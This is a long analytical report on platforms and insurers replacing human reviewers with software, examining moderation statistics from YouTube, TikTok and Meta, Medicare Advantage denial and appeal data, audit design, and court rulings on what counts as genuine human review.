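The removal figures come from WARC and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), and the appeal and reinstatement figures from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. By these counts, removals rose by 87% from the first quarter, although YouTube said they had more than doubled. The 87% figure overstates the change because the first quarter's total was about two million below normal. Removals were 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed nearly nine million videos.

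Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. The 161,000 reinstated videos are a minimum count of the software's mistakes, because nobody appealed the other 97% of removals. Uploaders also had less reason to appeal than usual, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel.

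According to YouTube, its reviewers normally found every quarter that millions of videos flagged by the software broke no rule. Without reviewers, YouTube had to rely on the software alone for such videos.

YouTube also lowered its standard of accuracy in some areas while it was short of reviewers, so nobody can say how many of the extra mistakes came from the shortage and how many from the lower standard. The figures don't measure how many harmful videos stayed up, and the software may have removed many that reviewers would have reached too late.

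YouTube had gone back to using more human moderators by September 2020 because the software had removed too many borderline videos, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). The company had long said it needed both moderators and software. In 2018 YouTube wrote that using machine learning "actually means more people reviewing", and in 2020 it said that reviewers' decisions also train the software.

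These findings are about software from 2020. Large language models should misjudge fewer posts because they can read a caption, a joke and a reply together, so their error rates can't be predicted from YouTube's. But a platform that cuts its reviewers today still has to choose between leaving up more doubtful posts and letting software remove them.

### TikTok's cuts since 2024

| Date | Place | Jobs |
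|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Malaysia | about 500, mostly moderators |
| October 2024 | UK | at least 125 at risk, in a division of about 500 |
| 2025 | Germany | 150, from the Berlin team |
| August 2025 | London | about 300 |
| July 2026 | Ireland | 667, partly offset by 320 new posts |
| August 2026 | Nashville, US | 250, including moderation staff |

The 2024 figures come from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The 2025 figures and the Irish total come from *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports the new posts, and *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers the American cuts. TikTok also cut safety jobs in Singapore in July 2026, according to *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*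 (The Straits Times, 2026).

In a 2024 email, TikTok told its UK staff that the changes would let it use technology for "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability", and promised closer work with outside contractors. One moderator said that some roles had already moved to countries with lower pay. In 2022, some Teleperformance moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 for moderators in the UK. When a job is cut in London, a contractor's employee may therefore review the videos elsewhere at lower cost. That saves money without reducing the number of human reviews, though the new reviewer may know less about British slang or politics.

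The Irish cuts went beyond moderators who work through a queue. According to a union letter that Israel quotes, the jobs at risk included those of specialists who write the rules and experts in particular languages and countries. These staff provide oversight and can notice when the software keeps making the same mistake.

TikTok defends its approach partly by citing how much its software already does. In 2024 it said that automated technology removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. For the second quarter of 2026 it put the automated share of removals above 97%. The company may have calculated the two figures differently, but a larger problem is that neither includes the videos TikTok failed to remove. If software removes 97 harmful videos and moderators remove three more, the automated share is 97%. If the company then dismisses most of the moderators and the rest find only one,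 the share rises to 99% while two more harmful videos stay up.

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators deal with what the software misses, including child sexual exploitation and terrorist material. If the software accounts for 97% of removals, the remaining 3% is more than five million videos a quarter.

### Meta's plan and its progress

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to switch only where the AI consistently did better than its existing methods. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. People would still write the rules and make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled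 accounts and reports to the police.

Job losses followed within weeks. In April Covalen, a Dublin contractor that works for Meta, announced that about 700 jobs were at risk. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, links this to Meta's plan. Most of the jobs were not in moderation. The Journal counted 720, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, the labelling of training data. In May Meta cut 8,000 jobs across the company, in a year when it expected to almost double its capital spending, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026).

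Xiao (2026), in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, summarizes a Financial Times article published the same day, June 25, which relied on people familiar with Meta's plans. The summary says that language models had taken over about 50% of requests for human review that year, and that human review might fall by more than 90% for certain types of content. Many news reports since June have overstated both numbers, saying that AI has replaced half of Meta's moderation and will replace 90% by the end of 2026.

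Later versions dropped these limits. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, gives 90% as a target for all moderation. Social Media Today (2026) attributes the 50% figure to Meta itself and describes a plan to replace staff. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025.

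Most posts never reach a person, so a large cut in moderators' work can affect only a small share of decisions. Suppose software decides 900 of 1,000 flagged posts and sends the other 100 to moderators. If a language model takes over half of those 100, moderators lose half of their work, but only 50 of the 1,000 decisions move from a person to the model. Whether this does any harm depends on which 50 posts the model decides.

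heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that insiders expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year and said its main purpose was to help pay for the company's investments in AI. Meta denies this and says it wants better decisions. Both motives could be present, and they conflict only where the AI is cheaper but worse. Meta has promised to keep its existing methods in those areas, but employees say the company is moving too fast and doesn't adequately measure how well the AI performs. Meta rejects that criticism too.

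### Reviewing products before launch

Meta also plans to automate a different kind of review, which it carries out before releasing or changing a feature. Reviewers assess, for example, whether the feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. Until recently, people did almost all of this work (WYSU, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, 2025). AI could take over up to 90% of the assessments, according to internal documents obtained by NPR (Burleigh, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, 2025).

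Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and leave "novel or complex issues" to people. However, the documents included assessments of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Some decisions in those areas may well be minor, such as moving a button, but if software decides which ones are, a dangerous feature that it labels low-risk may never reach a human reviewer.

Cost is a weaker argument for automating the review of new features than for automating moderation. Meta launches far fewer features than its users publish posts, so it can afford hours of review for each feature. A wrong decision about a feature can also affect everyone who uses the app, rather than only the author and viewers of one post. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, thought some streamlining could help, but that if the company went too far, "the quality of review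 and the outcomes are going to suffer".

### The case for fewer moderators

The comparison between the cost of a review and the harm it prevents has so far counted only the reviewer's time, but moderation can also injure the reviewer. RMIT describes moderators who had to watch beheadings and child sexual abuse, and reports that 140 former moderators at one consultancy were diagnosed with "severe" post-traumatic stress disorder. With that harm included, the total burden of some reviews is much greater than the wages alone. Software that is slightly less accurate than people may still be the better choice for sorting graphic videos if its mistakes are easy to correct on appeal.

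Software also reacts faster than moderators and can combine clues that they would see separately. Meta says its new AI detected an account takeover from a login in a new place, a password change and profile edits. It also says that one system stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If these results hold up, keeping the old process for the sake of human involvement would leave people exposed to fraud.

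Meta's broadest claim is that its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and finds 10% more violations. An average can conceal a worse result for a minority of users. In an invented example, people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, at the same rate in every language. AI then decides the same posts:

| Language | Decisions | People's mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
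| English | 900 | 90 | 72 |
| A smaller language | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 87 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall and 50% more in the smaller language.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The systems may still judge posts in some of those languages poorly, but even mediocre software may be an improvement where Meta had no moderators who spoke the language. Employees told the Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams had lost half their staff, and one employee said it had become "so much more difficult" to get help for a user with a complicated case. Meta replied that its enforcement has no political bias and that users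 can appeal.

The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. The increase fits the employees' account, but the group counts only the cases it hears about, and more people may have reported theirs as the group became better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken Meta's rules.

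Missed harm is even harder to count, because a user whose post stays up has no reason to complain. In July 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect minors from risks such as cyberbullying and predators, as Israel reports. The accusation followed several rounds of job cuts, but this timing doesn't show that the dismissed moderators would have prevented the harm. Platforms could measure what they miss by testing posts that the software left up because they scored below its removal threshold.

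### Fewer moderators or different rules

A platform can also remove fewer posts because it has loosened its rules. In early 2025 Meta dropped its outside fact-checkers and scaled back much of its proactive moderation, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. If more false posts circulated afterwards, that could be because Meta had stopped looking for them, rather than because it had fired moderators or replaced them with AI.

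The 2026 change should be easier to assess, since Meta says it does not change the rules. To isolate its effect, Meta could have both moderators and the AI judge posts from before the change under the same rules, then ask independent experts to settle the disagreements without seeing who made which decision. The experts would also have to check some of the decisions on which the AI and moderators agreed, because the AI learned from past decisions by human reviewers and may repeat their mistakes.

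Outsiders can check only some of what the companies say about accuracy:

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| YouTube reinstated half of appealed videos in spring 2020 | The published numbers of appeals and reinstatements, but not whether unappealed removals were correct |
| TikTok's software accounts for over 97% of removals | The published share, but not how much harmful content remains |
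| Meta's AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people | Almost nothing without the test cases, the results for each language and the definition of a mistake |

Google's *Transparency Report* publishes YouTube's data on removals and appeals, so anyone can see that removals in 2020 did not quite double. The public has to rely on Meta for the results of its tests. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the new AI's possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they also urged Meta, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), to publish its tests and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

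Such results would cover posts that nobody disputes. EU law requires platforms to involve people in handling users' complaints, and independent appeal bodies record how often they overturn a platform's decision, but both cover only decisions that somebody disputes.

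## What appeals and audits reveal about missed errors

When an organisation checks less before making a decision, the people affected have to find more of the mistakes. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses care must realise that the refusal is wrong, find out how to appeal, gather medical records and wait. The insurer pays for almost none of this work and never hears from patients who give up.

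### What happened to 1,000 requests

The most detailed recent figures on such appeals are in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG). The office collected data on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 from 19 companies, which together cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members.

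Out of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied about 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of those denials, and the insurers reversed about 21. Nobody re-examined the roughly 98 denials that were not appealed.

Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) reports 2,313 reversals among roughly 13,500 denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the appeal figures alone can only place the share of wrong denials between 17% and 99%. The share is 17% if every unappealed denial was right, and 99% if every unappealed denial was wrong, which would leave only the 132 denials that insurers upheld on appeal as correct.

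It is tempting to take the insurers' 95% overturn rate as the error rate for all denials. That would be right only if correctly and wrongly denied patients were equally likely to appeal. Each row of this table fits the published counts:

| Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed | Correctly denied patients who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 1% |
| 50% | 34% | 2% |
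| 95% | 18% | 20% |

The true share is probably below 95%, because a doctor has more reason to appeal when a patient clearly qualifies. But whether someone appeals also depends on factors unrelated to the merits of the case. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which only 58% of people with Medicare knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), a denial delays care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge for their hospital bed while they wait. Some patients with a good case will therefore go home instead of appealing.

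### Why insurers reverse their own denials

Even the 17% is not a firm minimum, because an insurer can reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time, for example if the patient's doctor sent the decisive document only with the appeal. In a Medicare programme that reviews home health claims, first-level appeals overturned 51.6% of denied claims in 2024. The trade newsletter Home Health Line reports that the most common reason was paperwork missing from the initial review.

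An insurer may also reverse a denial to protect its plan's star rating, the public quality score from Medicare. The rating falls when an independent reviewer disagrees with a denial that the insurer upheld. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse appealed denials rather than take that risk if they expect few appeals.

UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them. An appeal process that grants nearly every appeal doesn't separate wrong denials from right ones. Unless new documents explain almost all of these reversals, the company was either issuing bad denials or paying for care it still thought unnecessary. Awesome Capital attributes the overall reversal rate of 95% mostly to UnitedHealth, but the other insurers together still reversed about 91% of their appealed denials.

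The overturn rate on appeal isn't enough to establish whether reviewers rubber-stamped denials. A reviewer can read every page of a file and still wrongly deny the request because the insurer's rule is stricter than Medicare's, so the rate can be high even when review is careful. It can also be low when review is careless, since the people who decide appeals may defer to the first decision.

### naviHealth and the differences between insurers

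naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, handled half of all the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. HHS OIG questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. Across all insurers and contractors, the denial rate was 40% for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% for everyone else. naviHealth's rate for residents was nearly 50% higher than other insurers', according to the letter from members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

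naviHealth's higher denial rate is a good reason to examine its files, but it could partly reflect different patients. The overturn rate adds little, because 97% is close to the 95% for all insurers and has the same selection problem.

Denial rates ranged from 0.4% at one small insurer to 23% at Molina Healthcare, which handled 591 requests. Humana, which handled 26,450, denied 13.5%. HHS OIG said no particular rate is "expected or correct", but that financial incentives might explain some of the variation, since for-profit and non-profit contracts had different denial rates. Insurers replied that the data were two years old and that they had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all types of insurance.

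HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two more expensive kinds of care. The last column applies the same calculation as before:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
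| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

Denials of skilled nursing are overturned far more often than the others, but the three ranges overlap almost completely. Overturn rates are also an uncertain way to compare insurers. Humana reversed 14% of its appealed rehabilitation denials, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan reversed 86%. Humana's initial decisions may have been better, or it may have been less willing to overturn denials on appeal.

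### A random sample of denials

HHS OIG's earlier audit, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), avoided the selection problem by choosing cases at random. HHS OIG listed every denial that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, drew 250 prior authorization denials and kept the 247 that qualified. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked the files, and physicians judged those that depended on medical need. When a physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree.

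The auditors estimated that 13% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 19%. That is about 1,600 wrongful denials in a week, or 85,000 a year at the same pace. In the same year, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Using that reversal rate as the error rate for all denials would have overstated it about sixfold.

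Appeals also missed most of the errors. Three months later, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful denials. They had reversed every appealed denial in the sample, so the wrongful denials still in place were ones nobody had appealed.

An 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining waited five weeks for a scan, until her doctor appealed and sent more information. The panel found that the original request already contained enough evidence, but in appeal statistics the case would look like missing paperwork. In another case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare has no such rule.

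The audit also covered refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and found that 18% of those were wrong. Most of the errors in the sample came from staff overlooking something or from badly programmed software. One insurer's system should have sent certain claims to a person but didn't. The insurer discovered the fault only because the auditors asked about a $108 claim. It said the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

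AHIP, the insurers' trade group, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). On those figures, insurers wrongly denied about seven requests in every 1,000, a small share that still includes patients who needed the care. A better objection is that the standard was unclear. Officials at CMS, which runs Medicare, said insurers could add their own evidence-based criteria if these didn't contradict Medicare's rules, so some of the 13% of denials counted as wrong may have been allowed.

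The 13% covers all kinds of care in 2019, so it doesn't show how many nursing-facility denials were wrong in 2024. HHS OIG plans to examine a sample of files on care after hospital stays, which could help determine that number.

### What a sound audit needs

The 2022 audit sampled decisions at random, which is the first requirement. Every decision should have a known chance of selection, including those that software made alone. The sample must also be large enough. A sample of 247 gave an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points, which is too rough to compare 15 insurers. Halving that margin of error takes about four times as many cases.

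Auditors should also decide each case without seeing the software's score, the first decision or the reasons for it. In 2022 they knew that every case was a denial and had the insurer's explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree. The panel could also have biased the estimate toward agreement with the insurer, because it had to confirm each finding that care was necessary, whereas one physician's finding that care was unnecessary was usually final.

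Blind review is easier if the sample mixes approvals with denials. Including both also changes what the audit can find. Suppose an insurer approves 9,000 requests and denies 1,000, and auditors re-decide 200 of each:

| First decision | Auditors disagree | Estimated errors among all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 30 of 200 (15%) | 150 |
| Approved | 10 of 200 (5%) | 450 |

An audit of denials alone would miss three-quarters of these errors. An audit that checked only approvals, as CVS did when it counted its model's "mistakes", would miss every patient who was wrongly refused. Auditors should also report wrongful approvals and wrongful denials separately.

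Two refinements would make the audit results easier to interpret. Auditors can decide each case first on the file the original reviewer saw, then again with any later documents, to separate bad judgement from missing paperwork. Two auditors can also decide some of the same cases independently, to measure how often auditors disagree. If they disagree 10% of the time, a 15% rate of disagreement with the insurer can't be treated as a 15% error rate.

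The last requirement is to publish the method, the number of cases and the results. An organisation that keeps the results private can end the audit when the results become inconvenient, as U.S. Bank did with its below-threshold testing.

CMS is piloting more detailed data collection on requests, denials and appeals, and expects to require it from 2027. HHS OIG also wants the data to identify the contractor that handled each request. This would make unusual denial rates easier to spot, but someone would still have to reread the files to learn which unappealed denials were wrong.

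### Predicting which denials people will appeal

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to discuss using machine learning on naviHealth's cases. According to emails obtained by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the group's goal was "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. It discussed collecting better clinical information at the start and identifying cases likely to lead to an appeal.

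A summary of a second meeting, in January 2023, noted a "high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for care after hospital stays. It left for later the question of whether the company could use machine learning to flag cases that resembled appealed ones, and find out what it might do in clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal."

About 15% of naviHealth's authorizations came through a UnitedHealthcare website that lacked naviHealth's checklist, so staff more often had to ask for missing information. Fixing that would be an innocent goal, since it would prevent bad denials whether or not anyone was going to appeal. But the subcommittee thought the company might have been trying to prevent the denials people were likely to appeal, rather than wrongful denials in general.

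If 60 of the 120 denials discussed earlier were wrong, and a model could perfectly predict the 22 appeals, the insurer could approve those 22 requests at the start. Those patients would get their care sooner, and the insurer would receive no appeals. But 39 wrongful denials would remain, all affecting people who don't appeal, and the published figures would no longer show any sign of a problem.

The emails show only that employees discussed such a model, not that the company built it, used it or changed any decision because of it. UnitedHealth lost about 1,000 appeals in June 2024, which is weak evidence that it was not using such a model successfully, because a company that could predict and avoid lost appeals would not have lost so many.

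An insurer could put the same technique to better use by having people recheck every denial that resembled one it had reversed, whether or not the patient seemed likely to appeal. The model would still be trained only on denials that patients had appealed, so it might miss errors that mostly affect people who don't appeal. The insurer could check for these by having people review a random sample of the denials the model didn't flag.

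### Appeals in other systems

People appeal only a minority of refusals in other American insurance programmes too, but the results vary widely:

| Decisions | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% |
| Claims under HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |

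All three rows come from KFF. HealthCare.gov is the federal website where people buy their own insurance, and its appeal rate is low partly because many denials concern duplicates, missing information or other administrative problems. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying these claims concerned medical need. Appeal rates also vary within Medicare Advantage. People appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS's, so the two companies' overturn rates are based on very different selections of cases.

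In the EU, people can contest a social media platform's decision with the platform itself and then take it to an independent dispute body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions within platforms and that platforms reversed about 30%, leaving more than 100 million standing. Very few of those go any further. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* compares five independent bodies, which had handled only tens of thousands of eligible disputes.

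One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Centre reviewed the content and agreed | 1,193 |
| Platform did not supply the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

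The centre therefore disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review. Including the defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but most of those overturns would be due to missing files, not bad moderation. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains that the headline figure in the centre's first report, over three-quarters, also combined the two.

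These disputes cover both kinds of error, unlike an insurer's appeals, because people can challenge a decision to leave a post up as well as a decision to remove it. The centre disagreed with 63% of the disputed decisions to leave a post up and 52% of the disputed removals. People and organisations choose which posts to dispute, so neither figure is an error rate for moderation in general.

Account suspensions get the least independent review. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but platforms gave it enough content to review in fewer than 150 cases. It sided with the user in 35% of those. Most of its other decisions on suspensions went to the user by default. The centre's decisions aren't binding, however, and platforms don't consistently report whether they restored the account.

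## What courts and laws accept as human review

A court can rule that a company's review was unlawful without finding out how many of its decisions were wrong, because most of the rules that judges apply to automated decisions concern who decided and how. What counts as human review also depends on the source of the duty, which may be an insurance policy, a general right to a human decision, or a law that reserves the decision for a qualified professional.

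### Cigna's promise of a medical director

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients are suing over PxDx, the system through which Cigna's medical directors signed denials in batches. The patients say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna answered that its medical directors do decide this, because they approve or deny the claims.

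Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer in March 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of its own plan, but Drozd held that even with that deference, Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only a physician or another competent, licensed professional deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a physician who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

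But Drozd did not find that Cigna's physicians spent 1.2 seconds on each request. Cigna had asked him to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out that such a ruling doesn't decide the merits.

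The patients also lost several arguments. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that these three had received none. The patients believed that Cigna often concealed the algorithm's role, which would make a missing review hard to challenge, but they had no evidence of this.

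The patients still in the case want a court order changing how Cigna handles claims. Such an order could help people who never appealed, whereas paying one patient's bill would leave Cigna's method in place.

By August 2026 only two named patients remained in the case, after the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to drop a third. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and its witnesses' testimony covered both this case and a second PxDx lawsuit in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the patients ask in October 2026 to represent a wider class, and that arguments over that request end in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

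### UnitedHealth's promise of physicians

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients allege that the insurer used software in place of physicians. The software, naviHealth's nH Predict, estimates how long patients will need care.

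The plaintiffs' insurance policies stated that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care, and the case continues because of that statement. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those for bad faith and unfair insurance practices. Federal Medicare law already regulates how insurers make coverage decisions, and it overrides state law on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived because a court could resolve them by comparing the insurer's conduct with its own documents.

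Tunheim could let the patients argue that relying on nH Predict differed from what the policy described, but he could not let them argue under state law that it was unreasonable. An insurer that used the same software and issued the same denials might have escaped the lawsuit if it had promised nothing about physicians.

Medicare also normally requires patients to complete four levels of appeal before they sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealthcare made it almost impossible to finish. They said it issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last level. He again had to assume that these allegations were true.

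| | *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* |
|---|---|---|
| Who the company said would decide | A medical director | Clinical staff and physicians |
| Claims that survived | Breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition | Breach of contract, breach of good faith |
| Main claims dismissed | Unpaid benefits | Bad faith, unjust enrichment, unfair practices |
| Has a court decided whether the review was a sham? | No | No |

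According to Tunheim's 2025 opinion, UnitedHealth denied any use of the nH Predict software. It later told the court that it had used the tool since July 2019, except for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, says that nH Predict supports care and that physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These statements are compatible if the denial meant only that nH Predict did not decide coverage.

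### What UnitedHealth must hand over

UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases. The court refused. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins set out what the company had to produce in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
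|---|---|
| Documents on nH Predict's purpose, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
| Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The company's overall revenue and profits |
| Performance and disciplinary records of the care coordinators and medical directors involved | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
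| Government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Names of the staff who decided to end coverage for 300 patients | Names of the thousands of staff involved in all such decisions |

Elkins also ordered the production of documents going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so that the patients' lawyers can compare staff incentives and denials before and after. She did not rule on whether the tool made coverage decisions.

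These records should be more useful than the source code for deciding whether anyone reviewed the cases. The code might show how nH Predict estimated a 17-day stay, but not whether a physician felt free to approve 30. The order doesn't specify how the parties should choose the 300 patients, but if the sample is random, interviews with the staff who handled those cases could also show how often anyone departed from the estimate.

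The patients argue that members overpaid for insurance because the policy promised a kind of review they didn't get, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This argument doesn't depend on how many denials were wrong. On that theory, someone whose claim UnitedHealthcare correctly denied still lost money, just as a person who pays for a building inspection loses money if no inspector comes, even if the house is sound.

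UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected that the company had raised this defence more than a year after the deadline, but Elkins allowed it on September 1, 2026. Elkins also gave the patients until October 14 to submit their expert evidence, according to a minute entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the ruling, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class.

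News reports and social media posts often say nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the lawsuit, where it is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It therefore has the same selection problem as every overturn rate. No court has adopted it. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

A company's promise is a weak basis for human review because the company can stop making it. UnitedHealthcare, for example, could delete the sentence about physicians from next year's policies. California's law prevents companies from removing human review this way in the plans it covers. Drozd observed that Californians can no longer choose a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a licensed professional decide what is medically necessary.

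### Europe's test for real involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

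The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could pay someone to click "confirm" and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in joint guidance adopted in 2018, which requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. A lower court had accepted in 2021 Uber's claim that employees in its risk team had examined the cases, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show what the employees knew, what qualified them to judge the cases or how they had influenced the outcome. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court concluded that the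 human involvement was little more than symbolic.

Uber lost largely because it could not explain what its human reviewers did. The Dutch judges expected the company to provide that explanation, whereas the patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth have spent years extracting documents to find out what reviewers did. A company that keeps proper records can give such an explanation at little cost. The court didn't determine whether the drivers had committed fraud, so Uber's software may have been right about some of them.

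### When a score is already a decision

Sometimes one company produces a score and another employs the person who acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

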